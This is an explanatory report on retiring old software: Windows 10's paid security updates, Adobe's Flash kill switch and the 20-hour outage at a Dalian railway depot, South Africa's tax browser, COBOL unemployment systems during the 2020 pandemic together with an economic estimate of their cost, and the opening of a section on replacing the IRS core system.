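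A larger problem is that most of those who stayed on Windows 10 did not use the programme. *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* reports that by mid-2026, only about 14% of the Windows 10 PCs in Lansweeper's data had received the paid updates. A few of the others ran special editions that still had ordinary support, but most had gone months without fixes. Doubling the fee gives customers who aren't paying it no reason to leave Windows 10, and it may lead some paying customers to drop the updates and keep Windows 10.

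Those customers take on a growing risk. On September 8, 2026, Microsoft released fixes for a record 966 flaws across its products, and attackers were already exploiting at least two of them. Bissett pointed out that an ordinary Windows 10 PC outside the programme got none of the fixes. Libeer counted an average of 1,903 known, unrepaired flaws on each Windows 10 PC and 652 on each Windows 11 PC. Lansweeper sells software to companies worried about such flaws, but one would expect Windows 10 PCs to have more of them.

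The low take-up also limits how much Microsoft can earn from customers who delay upgrading. TechRadar's *Sticking with Windows 10 could cost business billions* reports an estimate by the software company Nexthink that businesses might pay as much as $7.3 billion for the first year, assuming 121 million PCs at the full $61 each. If only 14% of those PCs were in the programme, the total would be about $1 billion before discounts. This is a large sum for fixes that Microsoft was already making, but small for a company with annual revenue of more than $280 billion. Microsoft also earns money when a customer buys a new PC with Windows installed, so it gains least from customers who neither pay for updates nor move to a newer version.

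Paid updates for Windows 7 ended after three years of rising prices, and some people still use it. Statcounter put it at 3.8% of Windows use at the end of 2025, almost three years after the last paid updates, and at 0.6% two months later. That drop is too sudden to take literally. In Lansweeper's data, Windows 7, Windows 8.1 and XP together made up 1.8% of business PCs in mid-2026. For Windows 10, the more useful evidence will be how many businesses renewed in October 2026, when the price doubled for the first time, and how many of the rest moved to Windows 11 or simply stopped paying.

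## Adobe Flash and the Dalian railway

Microsoft ended support for old versions of Windows but left them running. Adobe went further with Flash Player, a program for viewing animated and interactive web pages. It built a cutoff date into the software, and on January 12, 2021, most copies that were up to date stopped showing Flash content. At a railway depot in the Chinese city of Dalian, staff lost the screens they used to plan train movements and spent the next 20 hours getting Flash to work again.

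### What Flash did and why it had to go

Flash Player was a plugin, a small program that a browser loads to show content it can't display itself. FutureWave created the animation software that became Flash. Macromedia bought FutureWave in 1996, and Adobe bought Macromedia in 2005, according to bit-tech's *Adobe announces Flash end-of-life plan* (2017). Flash Player 5, released in 2000, introduced the programming language ActionScript, which developers used to make thousands of games. The most popular were played tens of millions of times. Hackaday's *Flash is dead but its culture should live on* (2020) attributes this success to authoring tools that were quick to use and a player that ran on most home computers of the mid-2000s.

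Flash also suited organisations that needed forms, charts and control screens, because staff could open them in an ordinary browser. Some users never knew they had it. One reader of the technology site Slashdot described a client who could view their security cameras remotely only through Flash, a requirement the camera maker's literature didn't mention.

Flash was dangerous because it ran code from whatever web page the user visited. A flaw in the player could let the owner of a malicious page take over the visitor's computer. In 2015, hackers broke into Hacking Team, a company that sold surveillance tools to governments. The files they stole included a way to do this using a Flash flaw that Adobe hadn't known about. A List Apart explained that Hacking Team collected such flaws and kept them secret so that nobody would fix them.

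Adobe announced the end of Flash in July 2017, arguing in *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* that newer open standards, chiefly HTML5, could now do most of what plugins did. Browser makers were building those standards into their products and dropping plugins, and Adobe had worked out its plan with Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Facebook. Adobe probably had little choice, since a plugin is useless if the browser won't load it. Apple's Safari stopped loading Flash in September 2020, four months before Adobe switched it off.

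### Three dates and a hidden clock

Adobe announced Flash's retirement in July 2017, ended support on December 31, 2020, and began blocking Flash content on January 12, 2021. Adobe (2021) says it gave "more than three years' advance notice" and that this was enough time to move Flash content to newer standards.

That is true of the end of support. But in the 2017 announcement, Adobe said only that it would "stop updating and distributing" the player, not that installed copies would stop working, so customers seem to have had less notice of the switch-off than Adobe's figure suggests.

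The player checked the date on the computer's clock before running anything. From January 12, it blocked Flash content without needing a command from Adobe. The Slashdot reader with the camera problem set a PC's clock back and found that Flash ran again.

This design made the switch-off hard to discover in advance. Careful organisations test each update on a few isolated machines before installing it everywhere. Kaspersky's *A world without Adobe Flash* (2021) pointed out that this would not have helped, because Adobe had added the check well before its final update of December 8, and the updated player would have passed any ordinary test. A tester would have had to set the clock forward to see the problem. Kaspersky suggested that a delayed kill switch might not be the best way to shut down such a widely used technology.

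Adobe left businesses a way around the block. Its *Flash Player Admin Guide* explains how network administrators could add a list of approved web addresses to the player's settings file, so that Flash content from those addresses would keep running after January 12. Adobe did not support this arrangement, and businesses used it at their own risk.

A business could also pay Harman, Adobe's official distributor for companies, for support and security updates after 2020, much as Microsoft's customers could pay for extended Windows support. Harman also built custom browsers that could still run Flash. To use any of these options, a customer had to know before January 12 that it depended on Flash.

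### Twenty hours at Dalian

The Dalian depot handles train operations at about 30 stations for China Railway Shenyang, a regional railway company. Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from a bulletin the depot posted on January 15 to WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. TechNode (2021) translated parts of it and compared its style to that of a military thriller. The depot deleted the bulletin after it spread widely and drew mockery, but readers had already saved copies on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

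According to HotHardware's *Adobe Finally Kills Flash*, the switch-off took effect at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, which is 8 a.m. in Dalian. At 8:15, a station reported that it could not open the internal website that showed train schedules and the order of the cars in each train. Other stations reported similar problems over the next half hour.

Staff phoned colleagues, searched the internet and learned that Adobe had blocked Flash. TechNode's translation puts this discovery at 8:16, only a minute after the first call in HotHardware's version, so one of the two times is probably wrong. Technicians then connected to the affected PCs remotely and tried to replace the Flash player.

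They got the system working around noon by restoring backups, according to The Drive's *Adobe Flash Shutdown Halts Chinese Railroad for Over 16 Hours*. It failed again about two hours later. The bulletin's 2:11 p.m. entry reads: "The station is back in crisis. Once again, we cannot use the printer."

The depot divided its staff into a hardware team and a software team. By 10 p.m. they had restored most of the computers to an earlier state with an older version of Flash. Then automatic updates disabled Flash again. The technicians therefore had to find a copy without the date check and stop the computers from replacing it.

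At 1:13 a.m. on January 13, the team fixed its first station, Wan Jia Ling, and the people in the room cheered. About an hour later, staff replaced the hardware at another station, where they could not get Flash running on the existing machine. By 2:30 only one route was still out of service, and at about 4:30 the depot reported that every station was working normally. The bulletin praised the staff's "initiative, innovation, and brilliance".

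### What really stopped

Two days after the bulletin appeared, the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily reported in *As Adobe Flash stops running, so do some railroads in China* (2021) that Dalian's railways had collapsed across the city for up to 20 hours. It said staff could not view diagrams of train operations, put trains in sequence or plan shunting (moving cars around a rail yard). The Drive repeated the claim that trains had come to a standstill. HotHardware, which used Google's translation of the bulletin, also took it to mean that trains had stopped because it was unsafe to run them.

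The depot replaced its bulletin with a statement saying that reports of "complete paralysis" were untrue, that the fault had affected only newer computers and that trains had kept running. Slashdot's *When Adobe Stopped Flash Content, It Impacted A Chinese Railroad* carries a correction from the news site ZDNet, which found that, according to later Chinese reports, rail traffic never stopped but an internal system for traffic statistics did.

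The depot had good reason to play the incident down by then. Its first account is more persuasive, because staff wrote it to boast about their hard work, before anyone had embarrassed them. The parts that TechNode translated describe lost access to the dispatch system and a printer that wouldn't print. The bulletin's title, preserved on the Chinese fan encyclopedia Moegirlpedia, describes a day and night of effort to keep transport going at thirty stations. Apple Daily, The Drive and HotHardware don't name a single cancelled train or stranded passenger, which would be strange if a large city had lost its railway for most of a day.

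The claim of a citywide shutdown is therefore probably false, but the display failure and the 20-hour repair are well supported. It is less clear how much the failure slowed the work of arranging trains, and the depot's statement that it had no effect on transport deserves some scepticism. The depot's claim about newer computers is plausible, since older machines may have had versions of Flash from before Adobe added the date check.

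Reports that the depot installed a "pirated" copy may also be misleading. Adobe had given Flash Player away for free, so the depot didn't avoid a fee. HotHardware says the technicians took an older version from a backup PC that had been offline. The car site Jalopnik, which Slashdot quoted, interpreted "Ghost Version" as the name of a knockoff Flash, but TechNode's translation uses "GHOST" for the backup system. The copy was unofficial in that Adobe had stopped distributing it and told people not to use it.

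China also had a licensed version of Flash. Adobe had appointed Chongqing Zhongcheng Network Technology as its distributor for mainland China only, according to Adobe's *Update on Flash Player EOL*. A Slashdot reader wrote soon after the incident that anyone could still download this version and that it had no date check. If that's right, the depot spent a night restoring an old copy when a current one was available from an authorised distributor.

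The licensed version in China came with software that displays unwanted advertisements, according to BornCity's *China Flash Player shipped with malicious Adware*. Adobe said in 2017 that it would retire Flash "more aggressively" in places where unlicensed and outdated copies circulated, but in China a licensed version outlived the one Adobe distributed to the rest of the world.

### South Africa's tax browser

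The South African Revenue Service (SARS) had been preparing for Adobe to end support for Flash. By January 2021 it had moved its most heavily used forms to HTML5, including income tax returns for individuals. Other forms, such as those for excise duties and property transfer tax, still needed Flash, and SARS had planned to convert them during 2021.

SARS (2021) apologised "unreservedly" on January 18 and explained that it had erred in its "interpretation that the functionality would continue beyond the support date". The mistake is understandable, since Windows XP had kept working after its support ended and Adobe's 2017 announcement gave no reason to expect Flash to be different. Converting the forms was also a lot of work, because they contained many fields governed by thousands of technical, administrative and business rules. SARS had to build and test each new form before taxpayers could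 rely on it.

SARS first offered affected taxpayers a booking system, written guidance, a telephone line and a support hub for tax professionals. A week after the apology, it released its own web browser, which could still run Flash. The South African news site TechCentral called the browser a stopgap until SARS had converted all its forms. The browser was a reduced version of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and opened only the SARS website. It ran only on Windows, so people with other computers needed another way to file.

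Critics thought SARS was putting its own convenience ahead of taxpayers' safety. ITWeb quoted one security specialist who called the episode a national embarrassment. It also quoted a warning that attackers could use flaws in Flash to get into SARS's systems and then attack others. Stuff (2021) reported a calmer view from researchers at a group called Hack South. They said that Flash had no known unfixed flaws at the time and that taxpayers could file safely, but they did not expect it to stay safe for long without Adobe's support.

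The browser was probably much less dangerous than an ordinary browser running an old copy of Flash. The usual attack begins when someone visits a malicious page, and this browser could not open one unless an attacker had already taken control of the SARS site. The risk would grow if SARS failed to keep the browser itself up to date, and Kaspersky could find no published plan for updating it.

SARS could have extended the deadlines for the affected returns until the new forms were ready. That would have avoided the need for Flash, but it would have delayed revenue and left taxpayers waiting. The Dalian depot had no such option because it needed its displays the same day.

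### What three years' notice achieved

The notice worked for most of the web. Most websites had moved to HTML5 long before the switch-off, and few people were aware that Flash had gone. The notice also led SARS to convert its busiest forms first, so the switch-off affected far fewer taxpayers than it would have in 2017.

It did much less for organisations that had not recognised their dependence on Flash. The Drive suggested that news of the retirement had not reached China's relatively closed internet. That is probably not the whole explanation, because many of the Chinese readers who mocked the bulletin asked why the depot had ignored three years of warnings. The depot's technicians had to search online to find out why their screens had failed, so they evidently had not known about the retirement.

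Organisations also spend notice periods on other work. A Slashdot reader whose workplace needed Flash for many essential tasks said staff had recently received an alarmed email announcing that their software was about to stop working. This month's problems usually take priority over a deadline three years away, and some customers may have doubted that Adobe would keep to its deadline after Microsoft issued patches for XP once support had ended.

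Adobe tried to make the end more visible by displaying reminders on users' screens to uninstall the player, and some organisations lost Flash early when Safari dropped it in September. But a station clerk couldn't know from a reminder to uninstall a program that the train schedule would disappear on a particular morning. A short trial shutdown might have made that clear. If Adobe had made the player stop for an hour one day in the autumn of 2020, the depot would have found out that it depended on Flash while it still had months to act. SARS would also have learned that it had misunderstood what would happen in January.

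### Whether the switch-off made people safer

The strongest argument for a switch-off is that it protects people who have forgotten they have the software. A home user who had not watched a Flash video in years might still have had the player installed, and any new flaw would have exposed that computer. After January 12, the player would not run Flash content, even if the owner did nothing. Ending support alone doesn't achieve this, as XP had shown.

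The switch-off could leave organisations that still needed Flash less secure than if Adobe had only ended support. In that case, they would have kept the December 2020 version, with every fix Adobe had issued. To get around the date check, many had to go back to an older version that lacked the latest fixes, and block updates. Those without an old copy had to get one from a stranger, and Adobe warned that unauthorised downloads are a common source of malware. Kaspersky found that people were also publishing instructions for disabling the kill switch.

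An old copy of Flash, like a saved copy of an open-weight model, works for whoever has it, whatever the developer wants. The switch-off therefore worked best against casual users, who had little reason to resist it. Frontend Focus' *South African government releases its own browser just to re-enable Flash support* says that the switch-off prevented companies from continuing to use the software, as Adobe had hoped. That is broadly right, but the holdouts included a railway depot and a national tax authority, where a successful attack could do more damage than one on a home computer.

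The switch-off probably reduced the risk, because far more people had Flash installed than needed it. This is a judgement, since there is no reliable count of the people it protected or of those who turned to unofficial copies. Many of the people it protected would have been protected even if Adobe had done nothing, because browser makers were removing Flash at the same time.

Some Slashdot readers objected to the switch-off on principle, saying that Adobe was entitled to stop supporting Flash but not to disable it on other people's computers. Others replied that buying a computer doesn't give anyone a permanent right to Adobe's software. The owner of the security cameras had a more practical complaint, since the switch-off had left him unable to watch his building and he might have to pay for a new system. He had no contract with Adobe, and the camera maker had little incentive to repair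 equipment it had already sold.

A safer way to keep old Flash content is to replace the player with a program that imitates it. Ruffle, a free program maintained by volunteers, does this with new code, so it doesn't have Flash's old flaws, though Kaspersky cautioned that it may have flaws of its own. In January 2024, the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Items tagged flash* that The New York Times was using Ruffle to restore its archived interactive graphics, three years after Adobe had switched them off.

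## COBOL unemployment systems in the 2020 pandemic

When the pandemic closed much of the economy in March 2020, 28 of the 50 US states still ran their unemployment benefit systems in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Many states had spent years trying to replace their systems, but had to keep them running in the meantime because people who had lost their jobs needed their payments. The states ran these systems themselves, so no vendor could switch them off the way Adobe switched off Flash, using a cutoff date built into the player.

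Unemployment claims rose to ten times their earlier level within three weeks, and millions of people waited weeks or months for money. In early April, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, appealed for volunteer programmers who knew COBOL. "Literally, we have systems that are 40-plus-years-old," he said, according to Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously*. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the trouble COBOL caused.

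### What COBOL is

COBOL stands for Common Business-Oriented Language. *Built to Last* (Hicks, 2020), an essay by a historian of technology, traces it to Mary Hawes, a computer scientist at the equipment maker Burroughs. In 1959 she called for a meeting of experts from industry, government and universities to design a language for finance and accounting. They wanted programs that would run on any manufacturer's mainframe, a large central computer that processes records in bulk.

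The committee that designed COBOL used English words so that both managers and programmers could read the code. For example, an instruction to calculate a social security payment might read MULTIPLY EARNINGS BY TAXRATE GIVING SOCIAL-SECUR ROUNDED. By 1970 COBOL was the most widely used programming language in the world.

The Bank of New York Mellon had 112,500 COBOL programs in use in 2012, and the Social Security Administration had about 60 million lines of COBOL in 2014, according to Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down*. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) found that every state once used the language to pay unemployment benefits and that 22 had stopped by 2020. Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, emailed state officials and searched news reports and the records of a national association of state agencies. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Administrative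 Failures Plague State Unemployment Insurance Programs* found only 12 states using COBOL. The count depends on the method because most states are partway through some upgrade at any given time.

### Why so many states had kept it

The old systems worked well enough in ordinary times. In 2019, fewer than 2.5% of new claimants waited more than 70 days for their first payment, and the share was slightly lower in states that used COBOL than in other states. Governors had more urgent uses for money than replacing these systems.

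States also had little money for the work. The federal government funds much of the administration of unemployment benefits, partly based on how many claims each state pays. Funding therefore falls when the economy is doing well, which is the safest time to replace a system. Adjusted for inflation, it fell 30% between 1999 and 2019. In a 2017 survey, fewer than 8% of state agencies called their funding adequate, and nearly four in five described their computer systems as "barely functional" or in need of improvement.

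States that tried to replace their unemployment systems often failed. The Century Foundation, a think tank that studied these projects with two groups that represent workers, reported in 2020 that states had abandoned 26% of the projects by 2016. Another 38% were late, over budget or missing essential features, and 13% were still in progress.

New Jersey tried repeatedly to modernise its unemployment systems. In 2005 it asked companies to bid on replacing a payment system that ran on a 30-year-old mainframe, according to *New Jersey’s Worker-centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance* (Evermore, 2023). In 2008 it hired a large technology firm to modernise all of them. It also tried to team up with New York, because states had to modernise in groups to qualify for some federal money. Many of these groups broke up because the states' systems differed enormously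 and new political leaders sometimes wanted a change of direction. By 2015 New Jersey had a new website for claims, but the old systems were still running behind it.

### From a claim to a payment

A waiter who loses a job because the restaurant closes, for example, files a claim online or by phone. The state checks its wage records to see whether the waiter earned enough over a set period, and checks that the job ended for a qualifying reason, such as a layoff. The restaurant can dispute the claim, because employers whose former workers draw benefits may pay higher taxes. If the state approves the claim, the waiter confirms every week or two that they are still out of work and able to take a job, and the system sends the money. The federal standard is that states make 87% of first payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on the state's rules. Staff handle claims that the software can't settle.

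The surge in claims kept many people from filing. New Jersey received 7,910 new claims in the first week of March 2020 and 155,454 in the week ending March 21, or more than 22,000 a day. WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* gave 5,000 claims a day as an example of what programmers might have designed an old system to handle. Across the country, websites crashed, and phone lines jammed when people called instead. A survey cited by The Century Foundation found that for every ten people who managed to file, three or four tried and failed, and two more didn't try because it seemed too difficult. Some people who had filed heard nothing and filed again, which added to the load.

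New federal rules caused trouble at the later steps. On March 27 Congress passed the CARES Act, which created three temporary programmes for the states to run. The first paid people who don't normally qualify for benefits, such as the self-employed. The second gave up to 13 more weeks to people who had used up their regular benefits, and the third added $600 a week to everyone's payment.

Self-employed people have no employer to report their wages, so a system that checks employers' reports finds them ineligible. States had to build a different eligibility test for them within weeks. New York at first made them apply for regular benefits and wait for a refusal before they could apply to the new pandemic programme. Other states told applicants to ignore automatic messages saying they were ineligible.

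Changing the old programs was slow and risky. Evermore describes New Jersey's system as a poorly documented "black box", with some code older than many of the agency's staff. So many programmers had altered it over the years that a change in one place could cause a fault in another. The questions on the newer website didn't always match how the old system recorded answers. To settle a complicated claim, an employee might have to compare information on up to five screens and re-enter it by hand. Colorado had just one programmer maintaining its system before the pandemic.

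### Wisconsin's backlog

Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had updated and extended over 50 years. In earlier years it had rejected 50,000 to 100,000 claims annually, and a person had to examine each one. In 2020 it rejected more than 250,000, and the unit that reviewed them grew from 16 people to 140.

The number of reviewers grew almost ninefold, while rejections grew about two and a half to five times. Navarrete explains that the new federal programmes made each rejected claim more complicated, so it took longer to settle. In June 2020 the state was still working through claims from March.

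Other states also hired quickly. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's audit *COVID-19* (2021) examined 12 states in depth. They averaged 816 full-time staff working on unemployment benefits before the CARES Act and 1,539 by the end of July, plus 1,444 contract workers. These states still had trouble finding qualified people and had to train new workers remotely.

The delays hurt claimants most. After the act passed, states took an average of 38 days to make their first payments under the programme for the self-employed, and 50 days under the one that provided extra weeks of benefits. The auditors cited press reports of a man who had lost his home and car by the time his money came, and of a family that could afford only the "bare minimum" of food. New Jersey's labor commissioner said that frustrated claimants had sent his team death threats.

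Taxpayers lost money too. Four of the 12 states said their computers couldn't complete the usual checks for overpayments and fraud, in one case because the mainframe lacked the capacity to compare so many records. The auditors estimated that at least $39.2 billion in improper payments might go undetected. They calculated this by applying the usual error rate of about 10% to the whole $392 billion, so the figure does not measure how much the old systems added.

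### Why Congress chose a flat $600

Regular unemployment benefits replace only part of a worker's wages. During the pandemic, many policymakers wanted to raise benefits to near workers' former pay. Wendell Primus, an adviser to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, told Navarrete that policymakers knew the state systems were too old and slow to do this. Each state would have had to reprogram its system to calculate a new benefit from each claimant's past earnings, and the extra money would have arrived much later. The Bipartisan Policy Center also reports that the systems' limits influenced the decision to give everyone the same extra amount.

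The flat payment replaced a larger share of low wages than of high ones. A hypothetical worker who had earned $500 a week and qualified for a state benefit of $250 would have received $850 with the supplement, or 170% of their former pay. Another who had earned $1,200 and qualified for $500 would have received $1,100, or 92%. More than half of actual recipients got more from benefits than they had earned at work.

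The flat payment worked fairly well as a way around the old systems. States began paying it in an average of 25 days, sooner than either of the other programmes, and states with old systems started as quickly as those with modern ones. It also had the advantage of adding to payments that states were already making. But because Congress wrote one rule for the whole country, the slowest states' computers limited what the payment could offer everywhere, including in the 22 states that had paid to replace COBOL.

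### Measuring the cost of the old systems

Navarrete tried to measure what the old systems cost the economy. Unemployment benefits help limit a recession because people who have lost their wages can keep spending, which lets shops and restaurants keep more of their staff. If benefits arrive late, some of that spending never happens. Navarrete therefore compared spending in the 28 COBOL states with spending in the other 22, before and after the federal government declared an emergency on March 13, 2020.

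The spending data came from Affinity Solutions, whose records cover about a tenth of US credit and debit card purchases. The Economic Tracker, a public database, gives daily figures for each state as a seasonally adjusted change from January 2020. Navarrete used the figures from February 1 to December 31.

A small example with invented numbers shows the method. Spending in January is set at 100.

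| | Before March 13 | After March 13 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBOL states | 101 | 91 | −10 |
| Other states | 99 | 92 | −7 |

Spending fell by 10 points in the COBOL states and by 7 points in the other states. If the pandemic alone would have reduced spending by the same 7 points in the COBOL states, the remaining 3 points are the estimated effect of having an old system. Comparing only spending after March 13 would have given an estimate of 1 point, because the COBOL states started from a higher level.

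Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The study applies it to 50 states and 335 days with an equation that, slightly simplified, is:

$$Y_{it} = \psi_i + \phi_t + \beta\,(\mathrm{COBOL}_i \times \mathrm{Post}_t) + \mathrm{controls} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*Y* is the change in spending in state *i* on day *t*. *ψ* accounts for lasting differences between states, and *φ* for anything that affected every state on the same day. COBOL × Post equals 1 for a COBOL state from March 13 onwards and 0 otherwise, so *β* corresponds to the 3 points in the example. *ε* is the variation the other terms don't account for.

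Without controls, spending fell by 4.1 points more in the COBOL states. However, these states leaned Democratic and their residents were more cautious about Covid. Phone location data show they stayed home more, which would have reduced their spending even if every benefit had arrived on time. Navarrete therefore controlled for Donald Trump's share of each state's vote in 2016. With this control, the gap shrank to 2.8 points, which is the study's main result. It reached 4.4 points 11 weeks after the emergency declaration and was still 2.4 points at the end of the year.

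The same method applied to Labor Department records shows that benefits arrived more slowly in the COBOL states. The share of first payments that took more than 70 days rose by 2.1 percentage points more there than in the other states. Delays were common everywhere, and in the average state 18.7% of first payments between June and December took that long. The records probably understate the difference, because they leave out the time people spent trying to file and the entire programme for the self-employed.

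### The $40 billion estimate

Navarrete converted the 2.8 points into dollars by starting with a year's consumer spending in the 28 states, excluding things people seldom buy by card, such as cars, housing and health care. The result implies that this spending was about $4.3 trillion. The calculation covers only the 121 days from April to July 2020 when the $600 supplement was available, about a third of a year. A third of $4.3 trillion is roughly $1.4 trillion, and 2.8% of that is about $40 billion, or 0.3% of the COBOL states' economic output.

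*COBOLing together UI benefits*, an earlier version on the Brookings Institution's website, gave $105 billion from the same 2.8 points. It covered March 13 to the end of December, which explains most of the difference. The older figure still circulates, and Larson (2026) used it in *Don't Inhale*, a WIRED column, as a rough measure of what COBOL had cost.

Navarrete considers $40 billion conservative because it assumes no effect on the excluded kinds of spending, or on any spending after July. But it could be too high, for example because the calculation treats each dollar of lost spending as a dollar of lost output, though some of the money would have gone to imports. It also depends entirely on the 2.8-point estimate being right.

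### Whether the old systems caused the gap

Navarrete tested the result in several ways. Controlling for Covid cases and deaths left the gap at 2.8 points. It fell to 2.6 with further controls for poverty, education, city living, benefit generosity and the size of the restaurant and hotel industry, and to 2.4 with unemployment added. Using the governor's party instead of the Trump vote gave a gap of 2.0 to 3.0 points. Matching each COBOL state with a blend of similar states gave 3.7 to 4.8. The two groups of states had received similar amounts per person from three other federal programmes, so those are unlikely to explain the gap.

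In another test, Navarrete assigned the COBOL label to 28 states at random, repeated this 1,000 times and checked how often chance produced a gap as large as the real one. The real result was statistically significant at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The main estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 5.3 points.

The biggest difficulty is that states did not modernise at random. States with generous benefits, such as California and New Jersey, had often kept COBOL, while less generous ones, such as Florida and North Carolina, had replaced it. Controlling for the Trump vote, which is only a rough measure of how cautious people were about Covid, removed almost a third of the original gap, and a better measure might remove more. Caution could also explain why the gap lasted until December, even though many of the late payments had arrived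 by then. Navarrete suggests instead that continuing delays and the early loss of spending held back the recovery.

The effect also seems too large for the delays that Navarrete could measure. A study by Peter Ganong and colleagues, which Navarrete cites, estimated that the entire $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7%. Late payments in the COBOL states seem unlikely to have reduced spending by about as much, since only about two more claims in every hundred took over 70 days. Counting the knock-on effects on businesses and their workers, which Ganong's figure leaves out, would narrow the discrepancy, as would counting people who gave up on applying. Navarrete estimated that 4.5 million people in COBOL states had given up, but this result disappeared after controlling for the generosity of benefits.

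The results by income are mixed. Spending fell most clearly in the two middle income quartiles, by 3.2 points in the second and 2.7 points in the third. There was no clear effect in the richest quartile, which fits the theory because these people were the least likely to lose their jobs. But there was no clear effect in the poorest quartile either, and one would expect this group to suffer most from a missing payment. Navarrete points out that the data for the poorest are less precise and that they may have been the most determined to get their benefits.

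States that used COBOL very probably paid benefits more slowly, which probably reduced spending somewhat. The $40 billion estimate is best read as a rough guess. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that COBOL itself caused the loss, because Navarrete used COBOL as a marker for old systems in general. States with COBOL were also more likely to have ageing mainframes and websites that didn't work on phones.

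### Was COBOL a scapegoat?

Hicks argues that COBOL was blamed for errors and slowdowns caused by the website where people filed claims in New Jersey. The website used Java, a much newer language, and in this account the COBOL programs that processed the claims kept working throughout. Programmers rushed to answer the governor's appeal, but the states turned out not to need them.

Hicks blames budget cuts, in which many of the people who maintained these systems had lost their jobs. Accounts differ on whether replacements were available. Michigan Public's *'COBOL Cowboys' Aim To Rescue Sluggish State Unemployment Systems* (2020) reported a shortage of COBOL programmers, and Navarrete says some came out of retirement to help. But Hicks says that colleges still teach the language and that most members of a Facebook group for COBOL programmers are between 25 and 35. The group's membership is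 weak evidence of how many experienced programmers a state could have hired that April.

The claim about New Jersey's website relies on a single WIRED article, but it is plausible, because a website that crashes keeps people from filing whatever language the programs behind it use. Website failures can't be the whole explanation, though, since Wisconsin's 250,000 rejected claims had already been filed and were waiting for people to review them. In New Jersey, some of the trouble came from the poor fit between the new website and the old system, so it makes little sense to blame only one of them.

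Hicks also says that COBOL is easy to read and maintain. That is true of a single instruction like the one about social security, but much less true of millions of lines that programmers have been amending since the 1970s. A Java system of the same age and size, with as little documentation, would probably be hard to change too. Hicks and Navarrete disagree less on this point than they seem to, since Navarrete accepts that COBOL can do anything a modern language can.

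### Modern systems that failed

Florida had replaced its COBOL system before the pandemic and had one of the worst failures in the country. A 2019 audit found 17 major problems with the new system. By mid-April 2020, the state had processed only 4% of the claims it had received since the pandemic began, though it cleared most of the backlog over the following months. Florida had also moved all access to the system online, which shut out people without a good internet connection or computer skills. Some analysts suspected that the state had made the system difficult to use on purpose.

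Michigan's experience shows how much the rules built into a state's software matter. Its modern system had wrongly flagged workers for fraud and cut off their benefits. A new governor then put a former representative of claimants in charge of the agency, and managers turned off the steps that needlessly delayed payments. In 2020, Michigan was the second fastest at processing new benefits among the ten states with the most claims.

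The federal auditors recorded the number of days from the signing of the CARES Act to each state's first payment under each programme. The four states below show how widely these delays varied among both old and modern systems.

| State | Benefit system | Self-employed | Extra weeks | $600 supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Old | 6 days | 20 days | 9 days |
| Wisconsin | Old | 56 days | 90 days | 33 days |
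| Michigan | Modern | 26 days | 26 days | 13 days |
| Florida | Modern | 33 days | 60 days | 15 days |

On average, states that had modernised their systems started the programme of extra weeks of benefits 15 days sooner than states still planning to modernise, and the programme for the self-employed 8 days sooner. This supports Navarrete's finding that old systems slowed payments. But a first payment shows only that a programme had started. Kentucky was among the quickest to start, yet it had to open temporary offices to handle claims in person.

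The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General named two other main causes of the delays: a shortage of staff and late or unclear federal instructions. New software could not have solved either, and it brings its own problems. The Century Foundation found that many states paid claims faster after modernising, but also refused more of them and made worse decisions. One reason was that the new systems imposed stricter online checks that people were looking for work, which claimants found hard to use.

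### What has changed since

Nobody appears to have published a national count of the states that have replaced COBOL since 2020. Wisconsin hired Flexion in 2021 to modernise its system, under a one-year contract that the state could renew three times. Rhode Island, Connecticut and Oklahoma have joined Maine and Mississippi in a group that shares one modern system and its running costs. Only Maine and Mississippi had fully switched to that system when the pandemic began, and a state that joins may still need years to switch.

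Wisconsin's contract would cost $16.5 million if the state renewed it every time. Navarrete calculated that at this price, all 28 states could modernise for less than $500 million, far below the estimated $40 billion loss. That price is optimistic, given how many earlier projects went over budget or failed, but even at ten times as much, replacement would cost far less than the estimated loss. The decision is harder for a state, because its unemployment agency has to find the money and take the blame if the project fails, while most of the cost of keeping the old system falls on claimants and local businesses, and only in a recession. Federal grants can help, but in 2023 Congress cut the money available for modernisation from $600 million to $200 million.

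New Jersey was still running its main pre-pandemic systems in September 2023. According to Evermore, a new version of the database staff use to review claims had been close to launch "for years". In 2026 Larson said one might have expected the state to replace its system after the pandemic, which implies that it still had not.

In the meantime, New Jersey has been improving the system in small steps. It tested new forms on claimants and rewrote questions that confused them. For example, it replaced a question about whether they were "able and available" for work with "Can you start full-time work immediately?" Clearer letters and reminders raised the response rate in benefit disputes from 60% to 80%. The state judged this approach a success and now plans to modernise the rest of the system one part at a time. Claimants benefit sooner than they would from a single large project, and a failed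 step does less damage, but the old mainframe may keep running for years.

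## Replacing old core systems: the IRS and TSB Bank

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began replacing its main file of taxpayers' accounts in 2009 and still depends on the old one. The British bank TSB moved to a new system over a single weekend in April 2018, and for days afterwards many customers could not get into their accounts. Both organisations spent hundreds of millions of pounds or dollars trying to leave their old systems.

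Core systems hold an organisation's main records and do its essential processing, such as updating a bank balance or working out a refund. Other programs rely on their data, so a replacement has to produce the right results in the form those programs expect. The owner can't stop work during the change, as with the COBOL systems that pay state unemployment benefits.

### The Individual Master File

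The IRS has used its Individual Master File (IMF) since the 1960s. Each night its programs check new returns, payments and corrections, post them to taxpayers' accounts, and produce the data for refunds, notices and other systems. IRS (2026), a privacy assessment from May, lists the IMF's connections to more than 20 other IRS systems and to the Census Bureau and the Social Security Administration.

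Almost everything else at the IRS depends on the file's output, according to *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The IRS collects more than $4.9 trillion a year and pays out more than $640 billion in refunds, so even a short failure could leave millions of people waiting for money.

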